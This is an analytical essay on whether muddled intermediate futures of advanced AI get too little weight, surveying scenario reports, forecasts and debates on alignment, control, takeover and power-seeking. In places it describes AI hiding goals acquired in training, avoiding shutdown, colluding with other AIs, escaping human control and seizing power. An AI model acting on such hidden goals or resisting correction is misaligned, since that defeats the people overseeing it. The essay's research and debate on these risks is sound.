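# Are muddled intermediate outcomes neglected in reasoning about advanced AI?

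## What counts as an intermediate outcome

People who write about the future of advanced AI often describe two endings. In one, machines far more capable than people bring abundance and cure most diseases. In the other, humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. Intermediate outcomes ("the middle", for short) are the wide range of futures between these, in which AI changes a great deal but leads neither to near-ideal flourishing nor to existential catastrophe. Some researchers think the middle gets less weight than it deserves. Others think it is right to concentrate on the two endings because so much more depends on them. The two sides sometimes misunderstand each other because "intermediate" and "neglected" each have several meanings.

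The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), a set of five stories that British officials use to test policies, includes an intermediate future called Transformation Economy. From 2029, AI can do most of what a remote office worker does. Patients get better diagnoses and treatment, and science speeds up. Large companies run with hardly any staff, only half of the people who lose their jobs find new ones, and unemployment rises to recession levels. Two American firms hold nearly the whole market, and most of the profit leaves Britain. The AI systems generally do what their operators intend, which limits one kind of harm, but freely downloadable models still give attackers serious help. Managers approve the big strategic decisions but overrule the AI less and less. Large crowds protest against AI and populist parties campaign against its use, while the people who have gained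 from it support it.

### The basic terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches humans across nearly all cognitive work, and superintelligence is AI that far exceeds them. Google DeepMind's *From AGI to ASI* (2026) puts AGI at roughly the level of the median human and reserves the term superintelligence for systems that are superhuman across virtually all tasks. Other definitions of AGI are based on economic value, occupations or autonomy. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), much of the apparent disagreement about when AGI will arrive comes from these differences in definition.

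How capable AI becomes is a separate matter from how well things turn out. *A Medium Scenario* (Lenthall-Cleary, Gaboriault and Lopez, 2025) classifies futures by their technology, calling a future "medium" if AI has large effects but stops short of superintelligence. The outcome could still be middling with superintelligence or disastrous without it.

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes four kinds. Humanity may die out before it reaches technological maturity, by which he means productivity and control over nature close to the feasible maximum. It may survive but never reach maturity. It may reach maturity in a dismally flawed way that nobody can repair, or reach it in good shape and later ruin its prospects.

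Existential catastrophe therefore includes more than extinction. MacAskill and Assadi, in *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), also count a permanent global totalitarian regime and a future in which an AI takes over and conserves a few humans, much as people conserve giant pandas. Bostrom points out that extinction need not be a catastrophe, since *Homo sapiens* might disappear by changing itself into something better. Hilary Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, also considers and rejects "the extinction of the human species" as a definition.

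Expected value is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Bostrom gives the example of a cave that may or may not contain a hungry lion. If, to use invented numbers, the chance of a lion is one in ten, shelter is worth 5 points, and meeting the lion is worth −1,000, then entering has an expected value of 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 1,000, or −95.5. A sensible traveller therefore stays outside, even though the cave is probably empty. An unlikely catastrophe can dominate a decision about AI for the same reason.

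A scenario is a coherent account of one way the future could go, usually without a probability. A forecast attaches a probability or a date, so that people can score it later. The Government Office for Science gives no likelihoods for its five scenarios and expects the real future to combine elements of them. Events can therefore hardly refute one of these scenarios, such as Transformation Economy, but nobody can cite it as evidence that such a future is likely. Some texts contain both a scenario and a forecast. *A Medium Scenario* is mostly a story, but in its preface Lenthall-Cleary and colleagues call at least a medium future within five to ten years "nearly certain".

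### Five ways of being in between

An outcome can be intermediate in its final value, speed, or scope, in how clear it is who has control, or in how far people can reverse it. Only final value determines whether a future counts as extreme. The other four matter a good deal but are poor guides to final value.

Final value means how good the future is over its whole length, which can differ sharply from how good it feels to live in. In *A Medium Scenario*, by Lenthall-Cleary and colleagues, AI and robots do nearly all the real work by 2035. Ordinary Americans are reasonably comfortable, and medicine advances three times as fast as it did in the mid-2020s. Terrorists have tried bioweapons and cyberattacks, but the worst result was a two-day blackout over an area the size of Nevada. A stable oligarchy holds power, and most people spend their days on a social network that generates whatever will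 keep them watching. Judged by daily life, this is an intermediate outcome. But humanity also stays on Earth permanently and never masters physics. Under Bostrom's classification, that is permanent stagnation, a type of existential catastrophe.

Anyone who puts little value on settling other planets will find that verdict strange, which is a real weakness of the definition, but the verdict does follow from it. In *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, Michael Aird quotes the philosopher Toby Ord making the same point: if humanity's potential greatly exceeds its present state, then locking in the present state would be a catastrophe. Judged by final value, the intermediate outcomes are partial losses. Aird considers futures that lose some of humanity's potential but not the vast majority of it, and calls such changes "non-existential trajectory changes". He adds that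 they can still be important.

Of the senses of "intermediate", speed is the one people most easily confuse with value. Aird observes that people discussing existential catastrophe typically picture a discrete event with a clear start, though the definition also covers slow processes, including ones that nobody recognises as a catastrophe. *A Medium Scenario* describes a process that could qualify. In its 2035, the fertility rate is approaching 0.1 children per woman, which would make each generation about a twentieth the size of the last. If that rate held worldwide, eight billion people would dwindle to fewer than ten in seven generations, without anyone being killed. In the discussion below the scenario, its defenders expected a population collapse but not extinction, since some people would go on having children for religious or moral reasons. *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, a book chapter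 on existential risk, makes the related point that processes that look too minor to merit attention individually can still contribute to an existential outcome.

The effects of a sudden disaster can be temporary. The Black Death killed about 40 per cent of Europe's people between 1347 and 1352. Jedwab, Johnson and Koyama, writing for VoxEU, compared 165 cities and found that each extra 10 percentage points of mortality was associated with a fall of 8.7 points in a city's population by 1400. One to two centuries after the plague the effect was close to zero, and by the sixteenth century cities had on average regained their earlier size, though some never did. So evidence that AI's effects will arrive gradually is not by itself a reason to expect an intermediate outcome.

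Scope is how many people an outcome affects, and for how many generations. Bostrom classifies risks by scope (from a single person to all future generations) and severity (imperceptible, endurable or crushing). A genocide is crushing but local, while a worldwide tyranny that soon falls is global but does not permanently limit later generations. In Transformation Economy, owners and top professionals do very well, many other workers do badly, and countries without their own AI industry lose ground. The average across these groups might be intermediate, though few people in them would have an intermediate outcome themselves.

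Control can also be blurred. In Transformation Economy, managers still approve the big decisions. In Take-Off, the most dangerous of the Government Office for Science's scenarios, people also sign off on decisions, and they almost always approve recommendations that they struggle to understand. Someone working in either world would see much the same thing, a human approving an AI's plan. But the systems in Transformation Economy are generally safe, while the leading system in Take-Off hides goals of its own that it acquired during training. Blurred control is therefore compatible with both safe and dangerous AI. Clear control does not settle much about the outcome either. MacAskill and Assadi argue that under an unshakeable world dictator, the value of society could fall anywhere between the worst possible and the best, depending on what the dictator wanted.

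Reversibility concerns whether people can still change course. Lock-in happens when a distribution of power, values or institutions becomes effectively permanent. MacAskill and Assadi suggest this could happen through, for example, the creation of a permanent world government, decisions about the legal rights of digital beings, or the allocation of resources in space. None of these has to look like a disaster when it happens. People can also partly contain the consequences of an irreversible step. In one ending of *The future of AI*, a set of scenarios for policymakers from the Centre for Future Generations, a research collective breaks the safeguards on a powerful downloadable model, ransomware overwhelms retailers and town governments, and no one can recall the copies. Governments and companies then build up their defences until constant vigilance becomes normal.

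### Five worlds as a first map

*Five Worlds of AI* (2023), by the computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Boaz Barak, describes five possible futures. In AI-Fizzle, progress stalls fairly soon. AI still matters, but as with nuclear power, most of its early promise is unrealised decades later. In Futurama, AI changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. It does many experts' tasks at a small fraction of the cost but remains a tool. Most of the harm it does comes from human negligence or malice, and on the whole people are much better off.

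AI-Dystopia starts from similar technology but goes badly. Governments and companies watch everyone, huge numbers of people lose their jobs while a tiny elite grows rich, and rulers no longer depend on human subordinates who might refuse an order. The last two worlds assume AI that improves itself without needing human data or hardware and resembles an alien civilisation. In Singularia, this AI treats people as a benevolent god would and gives them unlimited abundance. In Paperclipalypse, it is hostile or indifferent, and humanity dies out, possibly too fast for anyone to notice a warning.

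Singularia and Paperclipalypse are the two extremes. Futurama and AI-Dystopia are intermediate: AI has large effects, and civilisation recognisably continues. AI-Fizzle mostly doesn't qualify, because AI's effects are too small. It has become harder to imagine since 2023: even in Slow Burn, the mildest of the Government Office for Science's scenarios, AI writes nearly all code by 2030. AI-Dystopia is intermediate only while there is some way out. If it became global and permanent, it would be the totalitarian regime that MacAskill and Assadi count as an existential catastrophe.

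Aaronson and Barak deliberately chose extreme cases. They followed a 1995 essay by Russell Impagliazzo, which described five possible worlds, each with a different answer to a central problem in the theory of computation. Impagliazzo's worlds exclude one another because each rests on a definite mathematical conjecture. With AI, Aaronson and Barak write, humanity could end up in a mixture of their worlds, in none of them, or in one after another. Even their two intermediate worlds, Futurama and AI-Dystopia, are therefore pure types, a good and a bad version of much the same technology, and they don't name the mixed outcomes in between. They concede that some people might call a future Futurama while others called it AI-Dystopia, just as people now disagree about whether the modern economy is a triumph over poverty or a source of inequality.

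One commenter, Malcolm S, said the list lacked a world that changes fast and in such a mixed way that whether it is good overall is a matter of opinion. The physicist John Preskill asked where the cyborgs were. Aaronson answered that a world with cyborgs would count as Singularia, AI-Dystopia or Futurama, depending on whether one sees life as a cyborg as heaven, hell or neither.

The five worlds also show how a scenario can become a forecast. The original essay doesn't assign probabilities to them, but forecasters have done so since January 2024 in response to Metaculus' *Which of Scott Aaronson's five AI worlds will come to pass?* (2024).

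### Four meanings of "neglected"

People who say intermediate outcomes are neglected may mean that others underestimate how likely these outcomes are. For example, someone who gives them a 10 per cent chance when the evidence supports 50 per cent has made a forecasting error.

It can also be a claim about attention, meaning what people write, fund and argue about. According to a commentary in Quartz, extreme stories are useful because they justify extreme responses, such as giving AI companies large sums of money or exempting them from oversight, whereas "the boring middle" justifies only careful work. That might explain why attention would be lopsided, but we would need a count to establish that it is.

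A third complaint is that a planner may have every probability right and still treat all intermediate futures as equally valuable. Suppose, with invented figures, that a near-best future is worth 100 points and has a 20 per cent chance, a middling future is worth 60 and has a 50 per cent chance, and a catastrophe is worth 0 and has a 30 per cent chance. The expected value is 20 + 30 + 0, or 50. Raising the value of the middling future from 60 to 70 adds 5 points, as much as shifting 5 percentage points of probability from catastrophe to the near-best future. A planner who thinks only about avoiding catastrophe will never look for that improvement. MacAskill and Assadi make this objection to Maxipok, Bostrom's rule of thumb that one should maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe. The objection fails if possible futures cluster at near-zero value and very high value with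 little between, a claim called Dichotomy.

Finally, intermediate outcomes may get too little work relative to what that work would achieve. Aaronson and Barak argue that, on the assumptions of Paperclipalypse, ordinary regulation could delay extinction by a few years at most, and only something like a worldwide, militarily enforced shutdown might prevent it. In Futurama, sensible regulation could keep society from sliding into AI-Dystopia. They conclude that one might want to concentrate on the other scenarios *regardless* of how likely doom is. This conclusion depends heavily on the assumptions about Paperclipalypse. If technical research or a negotiated slowdown could noticeably lower the risk of extinction, work on that risk would also be worthwhile, perhaps more so.

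A person can accept any one of these claims and reject the rest. Someone might think a muddle is by far the most likely future, and that most people underestimate its probability, yet still put all their effort into preventing extinction because the stakes are much larger. Someone else might think a muddle is unlikely but easy to improve, and want more people working on it only for that reason. A third person might accept the experts' probabilities and priorities and object only to newspaper coverage.

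## The case that the middle is neglected

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, is the best-known case for expecting a middling future. Published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, it describes what they regard as the median outcome, though they put no probabilities on it. By "normal" they mean that AI will transform society over decades, as electricity and the internet did, while people and organisations stay in control of it. They think utopians and doomsayers both mistakenly treat AI as something like a separate species.

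Narayanan and Kapoor also think their view gets too little attention. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they complain that the expectation of superintelligence "currently dominates the discourse". Many readers had looked for a compromise between their earlier essay and *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI automates AI research and superintelligence soon follows. They suggest that their own position may already be that middle ground.

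### From invention to diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the route from laboratory to society into four stages. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model. Companies turn it into a product, such as a coding assistant. Individuals start using it. Finally, organisations, laws and working habits change to suit it. Most of the economic effect arrives at this last stage. Narayanan expects this stage to take decades and thinks it has barely begun, even in software.

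Narayanan, in a set of slides also called *AI as Normal Technology*, lists things that slow AI at each stage from research to adoption. Researchers concentrate on the same ideas. A model that can do a task often can't do it reliably enough for a good product. Users need time to learn, and where mistakes are dangerous they need evidence of safety. Companies have to reorganise, and governments may have to change the law.

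The standard historical example is the electric factory. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July talk to machine-learning researchers, Narayanan (2026) used it to explain the delay. Factory owners first replaced the steam engine with electric power and kept the rest of the building as it was, which worked badly. It took 40 years to develop a better arrangement, with power wherever a machine needed it, a layout built around the assembly line, and new ways of training and hiring workers.

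Narayanan's team has also measured the gap between capability and reliability. An agent, meaning an AI system that carries out a multi-step task by itself, might score 70 per cent because it always succeeds at the same 70 per cent of tasks, in which case a company can safely hand those over. Another agent with the same score might fail unpredictably at any task three times in ten, which makes it nearly useless for unsupervised work. The agent benchmarks that the team examined did not distinguish between the two, so the team tested whether agents were consistent, handled small changes in their surroundings, detected their own failures, and failed in ways that people could repair. Over about two years of models from three leading companies, accuracy rose sharply while reliability rose by only 5 to 10 percentage points.

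Narayanan and Kapoor write in their guide that AI's effects will be gradual even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly, and that a new breakthrough shouldn't make anyone more sceptical of their thesis. In the July talk, Narayanan says the framework holds unless there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

### Resilience

If AI's benefits and harms arise when people deploy it, society can intervene at many points. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore favour resilience, which means spreading defences widely enough for society to absorb shocks nobody predicted. They criticise the alternative, nonproliferation, which means keeping powerful models in a few hands. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), they call nonproliferation brittle because it depends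 on a single chokepoint. Narayanan adds in his slides that it makes shocks more sudden when they occur, and that many proposed defences against superintelligence would concentrate corporate and government power. If AI turns out to be a normal technology, such measures would worsen ordinary harms such as inequality.

Governments have so far been reluctant to fund resilience. Narayanan and Kapoor think this is because it requires better everyday policymaking, and officials find it easier to justify rules for AI companies than changes to society at large. They warn that policymakers who don't invest heavily in resilience may have to take the more onerous and less effective measures. This is a substantial concession, because it means the moderate policy is an alternative to drastic action only if someone carries it out.

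A person can support these policies without believing the forecast. *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that Narayanan and Kapoor's policy conclusions may be right precisely because AI is abnormal. It says Western countries can't safely slow their defences while adversaries speed up their attacks.

### Two other routes to the middle

*A Medium Scenario* reaches a middling future by a different mechanism. Lenthall-Cleary and colleagues contrast it with "low" futures, in which new AI has little effect, and "high" ones, in which superintelligence brings utopia, dystopia or extinction. In their story, agents become reliable and learn to work for long periods, but their general intelligence stops improving much. By spring 2027 about 4 per cent of people are still smarter than the best models. The models can do most office jobs but are too weak to do AI research economically, so no self-improvement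 loop begins.

Diffusion is fast in this story. Reported unemployment rises from 6 per cent in the winter of 2026–27 to 25 per cent by the end of 2029, while the economy grows by 20 per cent a year. Narayanan and Kapoor expect nearly the reverse, with rapid invention and slow diffusion. Either account could be wrong without the other being wrong, which helps anyone arguing only that *some* middling future is likely.

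Lenthall-Cleary and colleagues offer an argument for the plateau based on alien civilisations. If civilisations normally built superintelligence, it would probably spread through the galaxy, and we would have seen signs of it. Perhaps they normally build something that leaves them comfortable and passive instead. But we may have seen no signs for other reasons, such as the rarity of intelligent life, so their absence is weak evidence about AI. In the discussion below the scenario, its defenders call the limit on intelligence plausible but far from certain.

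A third argument concerns the shape of the whole range of outcomes. *Why I do not have a strongly bimodal prediction of the distribution of future value* describes a simplified story popular among readers of the forum LessWrong. An incredibly powerful AI arrives; if people have solved alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals they intend, the result is close to utopia, and otherwise everyone dies. A graph of that forecast has two peaks, near 0 and 100 per cent of the value the future could have. The essay's author expects something more like the present, a compromise among many parties, and gives four reasons:

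- Weaker AI will change the world before any system can permanently disempower humanity, and on balance will make it more resilient.
- Intelligence is jagged, so an AI can be a superhuman mathematician without being superhuman at everything.
- Alignment may be relatively easy, but humanity probably won't use it for hugely ambitious moral projects, such as having AI carry out what people would want if they were wiser and better informed.
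- People will find it easier to trade with AIs than is often supposed.

The author concludes from these that AI welfare should be a much higher priority, partly as a signal to future AIs that humans want to cooperate. The essay also recommends AI advisers that don't flatter their users, and AI whose work is diverse and beautiful as well as correct. The author calls both lists quick and dirty, and they give reasons but no measurements. Still, the essay explains why someone might doubt *both* peaks, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor mostly argue against sudden change.

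### What the autumn of 2026 changed

In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of several famous open problems that AI solved that autumn. The solution is a vortex that develops a singularity, a point at which the equations of fluid flow break down. Quanta Magazine quoted the mathematician Córdoba as saying that ten years ago nobody believed the equations had a singularity.

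This counts against the plateau in *A Medium Scenario*, where the best models of winter 2026–27 are slightly less intelligent than an ordinary smart person and human experts keep their advantage in frontier research. Lenthall-Cleary and colleagues do allow superhuman performance on fairly narrow tasks with checkable answers, and a defender could put mathematics in that category. But the category would then include some of the hardest intellectual work people do, and the plateau would apply to much less.

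Narayanan's views on creativity also need revising. In July he said that language models seemed nowhere close to making the surprising connections behind great scientific inventions. He also called creativity the epitome of a task that nobody can verify, and said AI was much better at tasks with verifiable results. But a proof can be both creative and verifiable. It is therefore more useful to distinguish work whose quality is easy to check from work whose quality only becomes clear with long experience, such as running a hospital well.

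*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement published in Asterisk in November 2025, was also too cautious about the pace of progress. Both sides expected that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently. That prediction can be defended as literally correct, since a theorem isn't a laboratory discovery and humans had posed the Navier–Stokes question.

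Narayanan hasn't abandoned the framework. In October he appeared on The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026), where the host described him as believing that AI is similar enough to past revolutionary technologies for us to have a road map. A proof doesn't immediately change hospitals, courts or factories, but if no breakthrough counts against the thesis, something else must be able to. In the joint statement, Narayanan and Kapoor agree that their view will have failed if, within a decade, someone develops and deploys "strong AGI", meaning AI that learns, adapts and works with others at least as well as top humans.

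### Do institutions, markets and rivals push back?

Together, these works suggest an argument that most paths would end between the extremes, because institutions, markets and rivals resist rapid change, alignment may partly succeed, and power may stay divided.

Software is the hardest current test of the first premise. Coding agents now often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Narayanan answers that coding and debugging made up only about a third of a software engineer's work. The rest is deciding what to build and taking responsibility for what the customer receives. If agents made that third ten times faster and changed nothing else, a project would still take 70 per cent of its original time.

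That calculation explains much of why software engineers still have jobs, but it assumes that two thirds of the work stays out of AI's reach. A task that fills a programmer's whole day usually includes some planning and testing as well as typing. In *AI is not a normal technology*, theahura (2026) argues that the whole dispute depends on whether AI will eventually cover the full range of human abilities. To get there, theahura proposes paying enough people to record themselves doing a task, then training the next model on the recordings. This might work poorly for skills that depend on trust or local knowledge, but it shifts the burden of proof to anyone who thinks a particular task will stay human.

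*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, the team behind *AI 2027*, disputes the claims that advanced AI will be slow to spread and that AI progress has strict speed limits. The joint statement shows that the first claim depends heavily on what "advanced" means. Both sides accept that people can usually move to other tasks when AI automates one of theirs, and that strong AGI would be better than people at making that move. Diffusion could therefore stay slow even with very capable tools, but this is much less likely with AI workers who can also reorganise the firm.

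An AI company faces fewer of these barriers internally, because it can use its agents to develop the next model without an outside customer's permission. In *At a glance*, Narayanan and Kapoor list an August 2026 essay, based on two case studies, which reports that agents can't yet do open-ended AI research. Two cases from the summer are thin evidence of what agents can do by December. Narayanan's stronger point is that even a successful loop of AI improving AI would run into limits outside the laboratory. New medical treatments often need trials that involve thousands of patients and last 10 to 15 years, and chaos makes a precise weather forecast a year ahead practically impossible, however capable the forecaster.

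Those examples are all beneficial uses. Someone planning a cyberattack doesn't have to wait for a clinical trial or retrain a workforce, so friction slows useful applications more than malicious ones. If growth is fast, friction is still a decent reason to expect the economy to change gradually, but it gives us little reason to expect safety.

### Can alignment succeed in part?

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument doesn't depend on alignment succeeding. In their guide, they write that people can control AI without aligning it, and that doing so doesn't seem particularly hard. They compare future workers to crane operators, who decide where the load goes while the machine lifts it. In the July talk, Narayanan adds that a world where AIs own and run companies would be a disaster for human dignity and democracy, even if the AIs were all perfectly aligned.

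The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, rejects control without alignment, and this disagreement matters more for the final outcome than the one about diffusion. In the joint statement, both sides agree that alignment is unsolved, that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, and that no current AI should have autonomous control of critical systems. They disagree about what happens later. The AI Futures Project expects other control mechanisms to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman, because people will understand less and less of what they check. Alignment methods were still imperfect in late 2026, so the premise rests on control for now, and control is the first thing that rapid growth in capability would erode.

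The essay against a bimodal prediction is in a stronger position on this point, because its author thinks alignment itself may be relatively easy. If methods that work on today's models also work on far stronger ones, speed matters less. Partial success could then mean that AIs broadly follow instructions while people still disagree about what to ask for. It could also mean that AIs behave well almost all the time but very badly on a few important occasions, which might not be a middling outcome.

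### Will power stay divided?

No company has turned a lead in AI into general dominance. One speaker in the Council on Foreign Relations' discussion *The AI Trilemma* describes two views of whether that could change. The first is that a model strong enough to write the code for its successor would send its owner's power "vertical" and end the contest. The second is that getting a model into armies, ministries and firms involves so much friction that having the best one isn't decisive. Narayanan holds a version of the second view, and rejects comparisons with the Manhattan Project because he sees no capability milestone that would release AI's economic value all at once.

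*A Medium Scenario* gives a more political reason. The tech executives strong enough to attempt a coup already get most of what they want from the government, while weaker rivals lack the means to overturn them. This division of power among a few oligarchs depends on nobody having superintelligence. If one developer gained a large secret lead, the balance could break before others knew about the lead. Both sides of the joint statement call rapid, secret improvement dangerous and want governments to watch for it.

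Divided power can also end badly. *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026) argues that the benefits of AI depend on stability among competing actors, and that this stability requires a global security architecture. Fast growth would leave less time to build one. So this premise holds under rapid progress only if rivals both advance at a similar pace and avoid destroying one another.

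### Do most paths then end between the poles?

The conclusion is attractive because each extreme seems to require several things to happen together. Suppose that a catastrophe occurs only if pushback, alignment and the division of power all fail, and a near-best future only if all three go well. If each independently has an even chance of going well (an invented figure), each extreme has a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5 per cent, and the middle has the remaining 75 per cent.

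The three probably aren't independent. Suppose advanced AI is equally likely to be hard or easy to control. If it is hard, each of the three fails nine times in ten, and if it is easy, each fails one time in ten. Each still has an even chance of failing overall, but the probability that all three fail is now half of 0.9³ plus half of 0.1³, or 36.5 per cent. All three succeeding is equally likely, so the middle shrinks to 27 per cent. Listing many obstacles to an extreme outcome therefore proves little unless they would fail for different reasons. Rapid growth in capability is an obvious shared reason, since it strains institutions, human oversight and the balance of power at the same time.

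Narayanan and Kapoor come close to accepting this about their own forecast. They warn against mixing their worldview with that of *AI 2027*, and say that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be completely wrong than slightly wrong. A reader unsure which worldview is correct should therefore put substantial weight on each and less on blends of the two. That reader would give the middle more weight than *AI 2027* does, but would still take the extremes seriously.

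Their forecast also stops at a world with AI far beyond today's, and their essay says that what comes after is unknown. *Is "AI as normal technology" a misnomer?* cites an interview in which Narayanan describes chief executives handing most or all of their big decisions to AI oracles, and questions whether "normal" is the right word for that. In such a world people could lose their influence without any sudden break, a process called gradual disempowerment. The case for the middle is therefore stronger for the coming decades than for the final value of the future.

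## The case for concentrating on extremes

People who concentrate on the extremes can accept that the next few decades may be muddled. Some think the muddle would end once AI became far more capable than people. Others argue that the worst outcomes matter so much more than middling ones that even a small chance of them should dominate decisions. A third argument is that people learn from mistakes they survive, so planning ahead is most valuable where a mistake would be final. Each argument could be right even if the others are wrong.

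### Would superintelligence leave a stable middle?

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current methods, everyone on Earth will die. According to *IABIED Book Review*, sophisticated critics most dispute the claim that aligning such a system is extremely hard. Yudkowsky and Soares think human values are a tiny fraction of the goals an AI could end up with, and that training is a poor way to instil them. The reviewer illustrates the problem with a 2022 experiment in which researchers trained an AI to collect a coin that always lay at the end of a video game level. When they moved the coin, the AI still ran to the end and rarely picked the coin up. It had learned a goal that fitted its training just as well as the intended one.

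A narrow miss could still lead to a middling future, in which an AI cares about people a little and leaves them a modest share of the world. Yudkowsky and Soares reject this hope in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that an AI that acts nicely 95 per cent of the time isn't 95 per cent nice, because its reasons for acting nicely may stop applying once it has more options. They also distinguish an AI that has all of human values at a low weight, which might set aside a corner of the universe where people flourish, from one that has only fragments of them. The second kind, with something like curiosity and a wish to conserve nature, might keep an edited version of humanity that it finds more agreeable.

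Optimisation can turn a small gap in values into a large loss. In *If current AIs are mostly weird in extreme cases, what's the problem?*, also from the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares quote the computer scientist Stuart Russell's observation that a system whose objective covers only some variables will often push the rest to extreme values. Suppose an AI maximises a factory's output, each litre of river water adds to that output, and nothing in the AI's goal concerns the river. The AI would do best by its goal if it used all the water, however little each litre adds. People can stop a weak AI from doing this but might not be able to stop a superintelligence.

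Soares makes the same point with horses in *But why would the AI kill us?*. Plenty of horses still exist, though they are no longer economically useful, because some people enjoy having them around. Humans would be safe if AI preferred having them around to anything else it could make from the same matter. On this view, an AI either shares people's aims in the way that matters or overrides those aims.

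Intermediate outcomes seem to be missing partly because of how "existential catastrophe" is defined. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine several ways an AI could care a tiny bit about "free people getting what they want". It might govern humanity by the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years, or build people one small habitable world and satisfy their spiteful wishes along with their kind ones. Some of these futures might be tolerable to live in for a long time, but they would still count as existential catastrophes, as would the comfortable stagnation in *A Medium Scenario*.

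Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, reaches a similar conclusion without assuming that alignment is hard. Commenting on a 2023 survey of AI researchers, he called it wise to be highly uncertain about the results of superhuman AI, but wrote that expecting a middling outcome "makes little sense". High uncertainty is easy to confuse with expecting a middling outcome, because someone who thinks utopia and extinction are equally likely has an *average* forecast halfway between them, even though they don't expect a world that resembles that average. Mowshowitz was discussing AI that does every task better and more cheaply than people, and he couldn't see how the world would stay normal for long after that.

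He did think of one neutral ending, in which someone builds a superintelligence, uses it to make sure nobody else builds one, and otherwise leaves everything alone. He doesn't take this ending very seriously, but it is a real exception. The middle would last because a superintelligence existed and its owners had limited its use. The argument that no stable middle is possible must therefore also assume that nobody will be both able and willing to impose such limits.

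### Partial alignment and divided power

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, questions whether an imperfect AI would override humanity. The usual argument is that power helps with almost any goal, so AIs with almost any goal will seek it. Thorstad replies that money would help with many of his own goals, yet he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. A catastrophe requires an AI that wants power so much that it would permanently disempower humanity to get it. Slightly overvaluing green tea would make an AI misaligned without making it want power that much.

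Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to state the power-seeking argument mathematically. In a simple version of their model, an agent can shut down, which leads to a single state, or enter one of two rooms that each lead to several further states. Most ways of shuffling the agent's values among these states put the highest value on a state other than shutdown. Most possible agents would therefore avoid being switched off.

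Thorstad thinks this count reveals little about the agents that people will build. Someone who meets an old lady at a crossing could help, rob, blackmail or murder her. Three of the four options are crimes, but that doesn't make crime three times as likely as help. He also imagines replacing shutdown with "Dreamland", a large network of states that an agent can never leave, all of them harmless, such as counting sheep. The same counting method implies that most agents would go there. So either AI is easy to make safe, or counting states is a bad way to predict what AI will do.

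These are good objections to the theorem, but Thorstad's evidence that capable AI would have moderate goals is weaker. He asked GPT-4o, by now an old model, to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked whether it would give everyone alive tumours to speed up research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. But an AI can know what people mean by harm without caring about it, and a conversation is a poor test of what it would do with real power.

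In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Joe Carlsmith suggests a more practical form of partial alignment. He accepts that an AI with slightly wrong values would produce a nearly worthless world if it optimised for them hard enough over the long term, so he wants to avoid building AIs that pursue long-term goals of their own. An AI that follows instructions, and refuses to deceive people or resist shutdown, could have quite alien motives and still be safe. Its refusals would only have to hold in the dangerous situations it actually met. Carlsmith compares such an AI to image classifiers, which make some mistakes that no human would make but are often reliable enough to use.

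Yudkowsky and Soares think this project will fail too. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* points out that they barely defend their premise that nobody can soon build a superintelligence without giving it the power to develop and pursue long-term goals. The premise may be true, since companies want agents that can run long projects by themselves. Carlsmith himself says that relying on smarter-than-human AIs with strange drives to turn down power "seems extremely dangerous". He is more hopeful about AIs of intermediate ability, which could help researchers make the next generation safe.

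If Carlsmith's approach works, people will still have to decide what to ask for. In his answer to *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, William MacAskill writes that he expects humanity to spoil the future even if alignment goes fine. An obedient superintelligence could lead to a mediocre future by doing what mediocre leaders told it to do. This possibility is a serious problem for the claim that superintelligence leaves only two outcomes, because it doesn't depend on AI being weak or half-aligned.

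Divided power might also preserve an intermediate outcome. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a deterrence regime called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which a state that tried to gain AI dominance could expect its rivals to sabotage the project. This regime might keep several powers in balance for years, but that balance, like the one among oligarchs in *A Medium Scenario*, depends on nobody having superintelligence.

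Some people hope that several superintelligences would police one another. In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, Yudkowsky replies that they would do better by making a deal with each other, and would have no reason to spare the Earth or its sunlight for people. That follows if none of them cares about humans. If even one did, or answered to a human government, it could bargain on people's behalf. Divided power therefore helps most when alignment has at least partly succeeded, so it is not a fully separate safeguard.

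MacAskill also thinks people could bargain with AIs directly. In an interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin, he proposes training AIs to be very averse to risk, paying them for their work, and building institutions that let people make credible contracts with them. Suppose a risk-averse AI's satisfaction is the square root of its share of the world's resources. A one-in-ten chance of seizing everything is worth 0.1 to it, while a guaranteed 2 per cent is worth about 0.14, so it would accept a contract for the 2 per cent. But if its chance of success rose to 90 per cent, people would have to offer it more than 81 per cent of everything. Contracts could therefore stabilise a world in which AI might lose a conflict, but they would be far less useful once AI was almost sure to win.

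### How far do the worst outcomes dominate?

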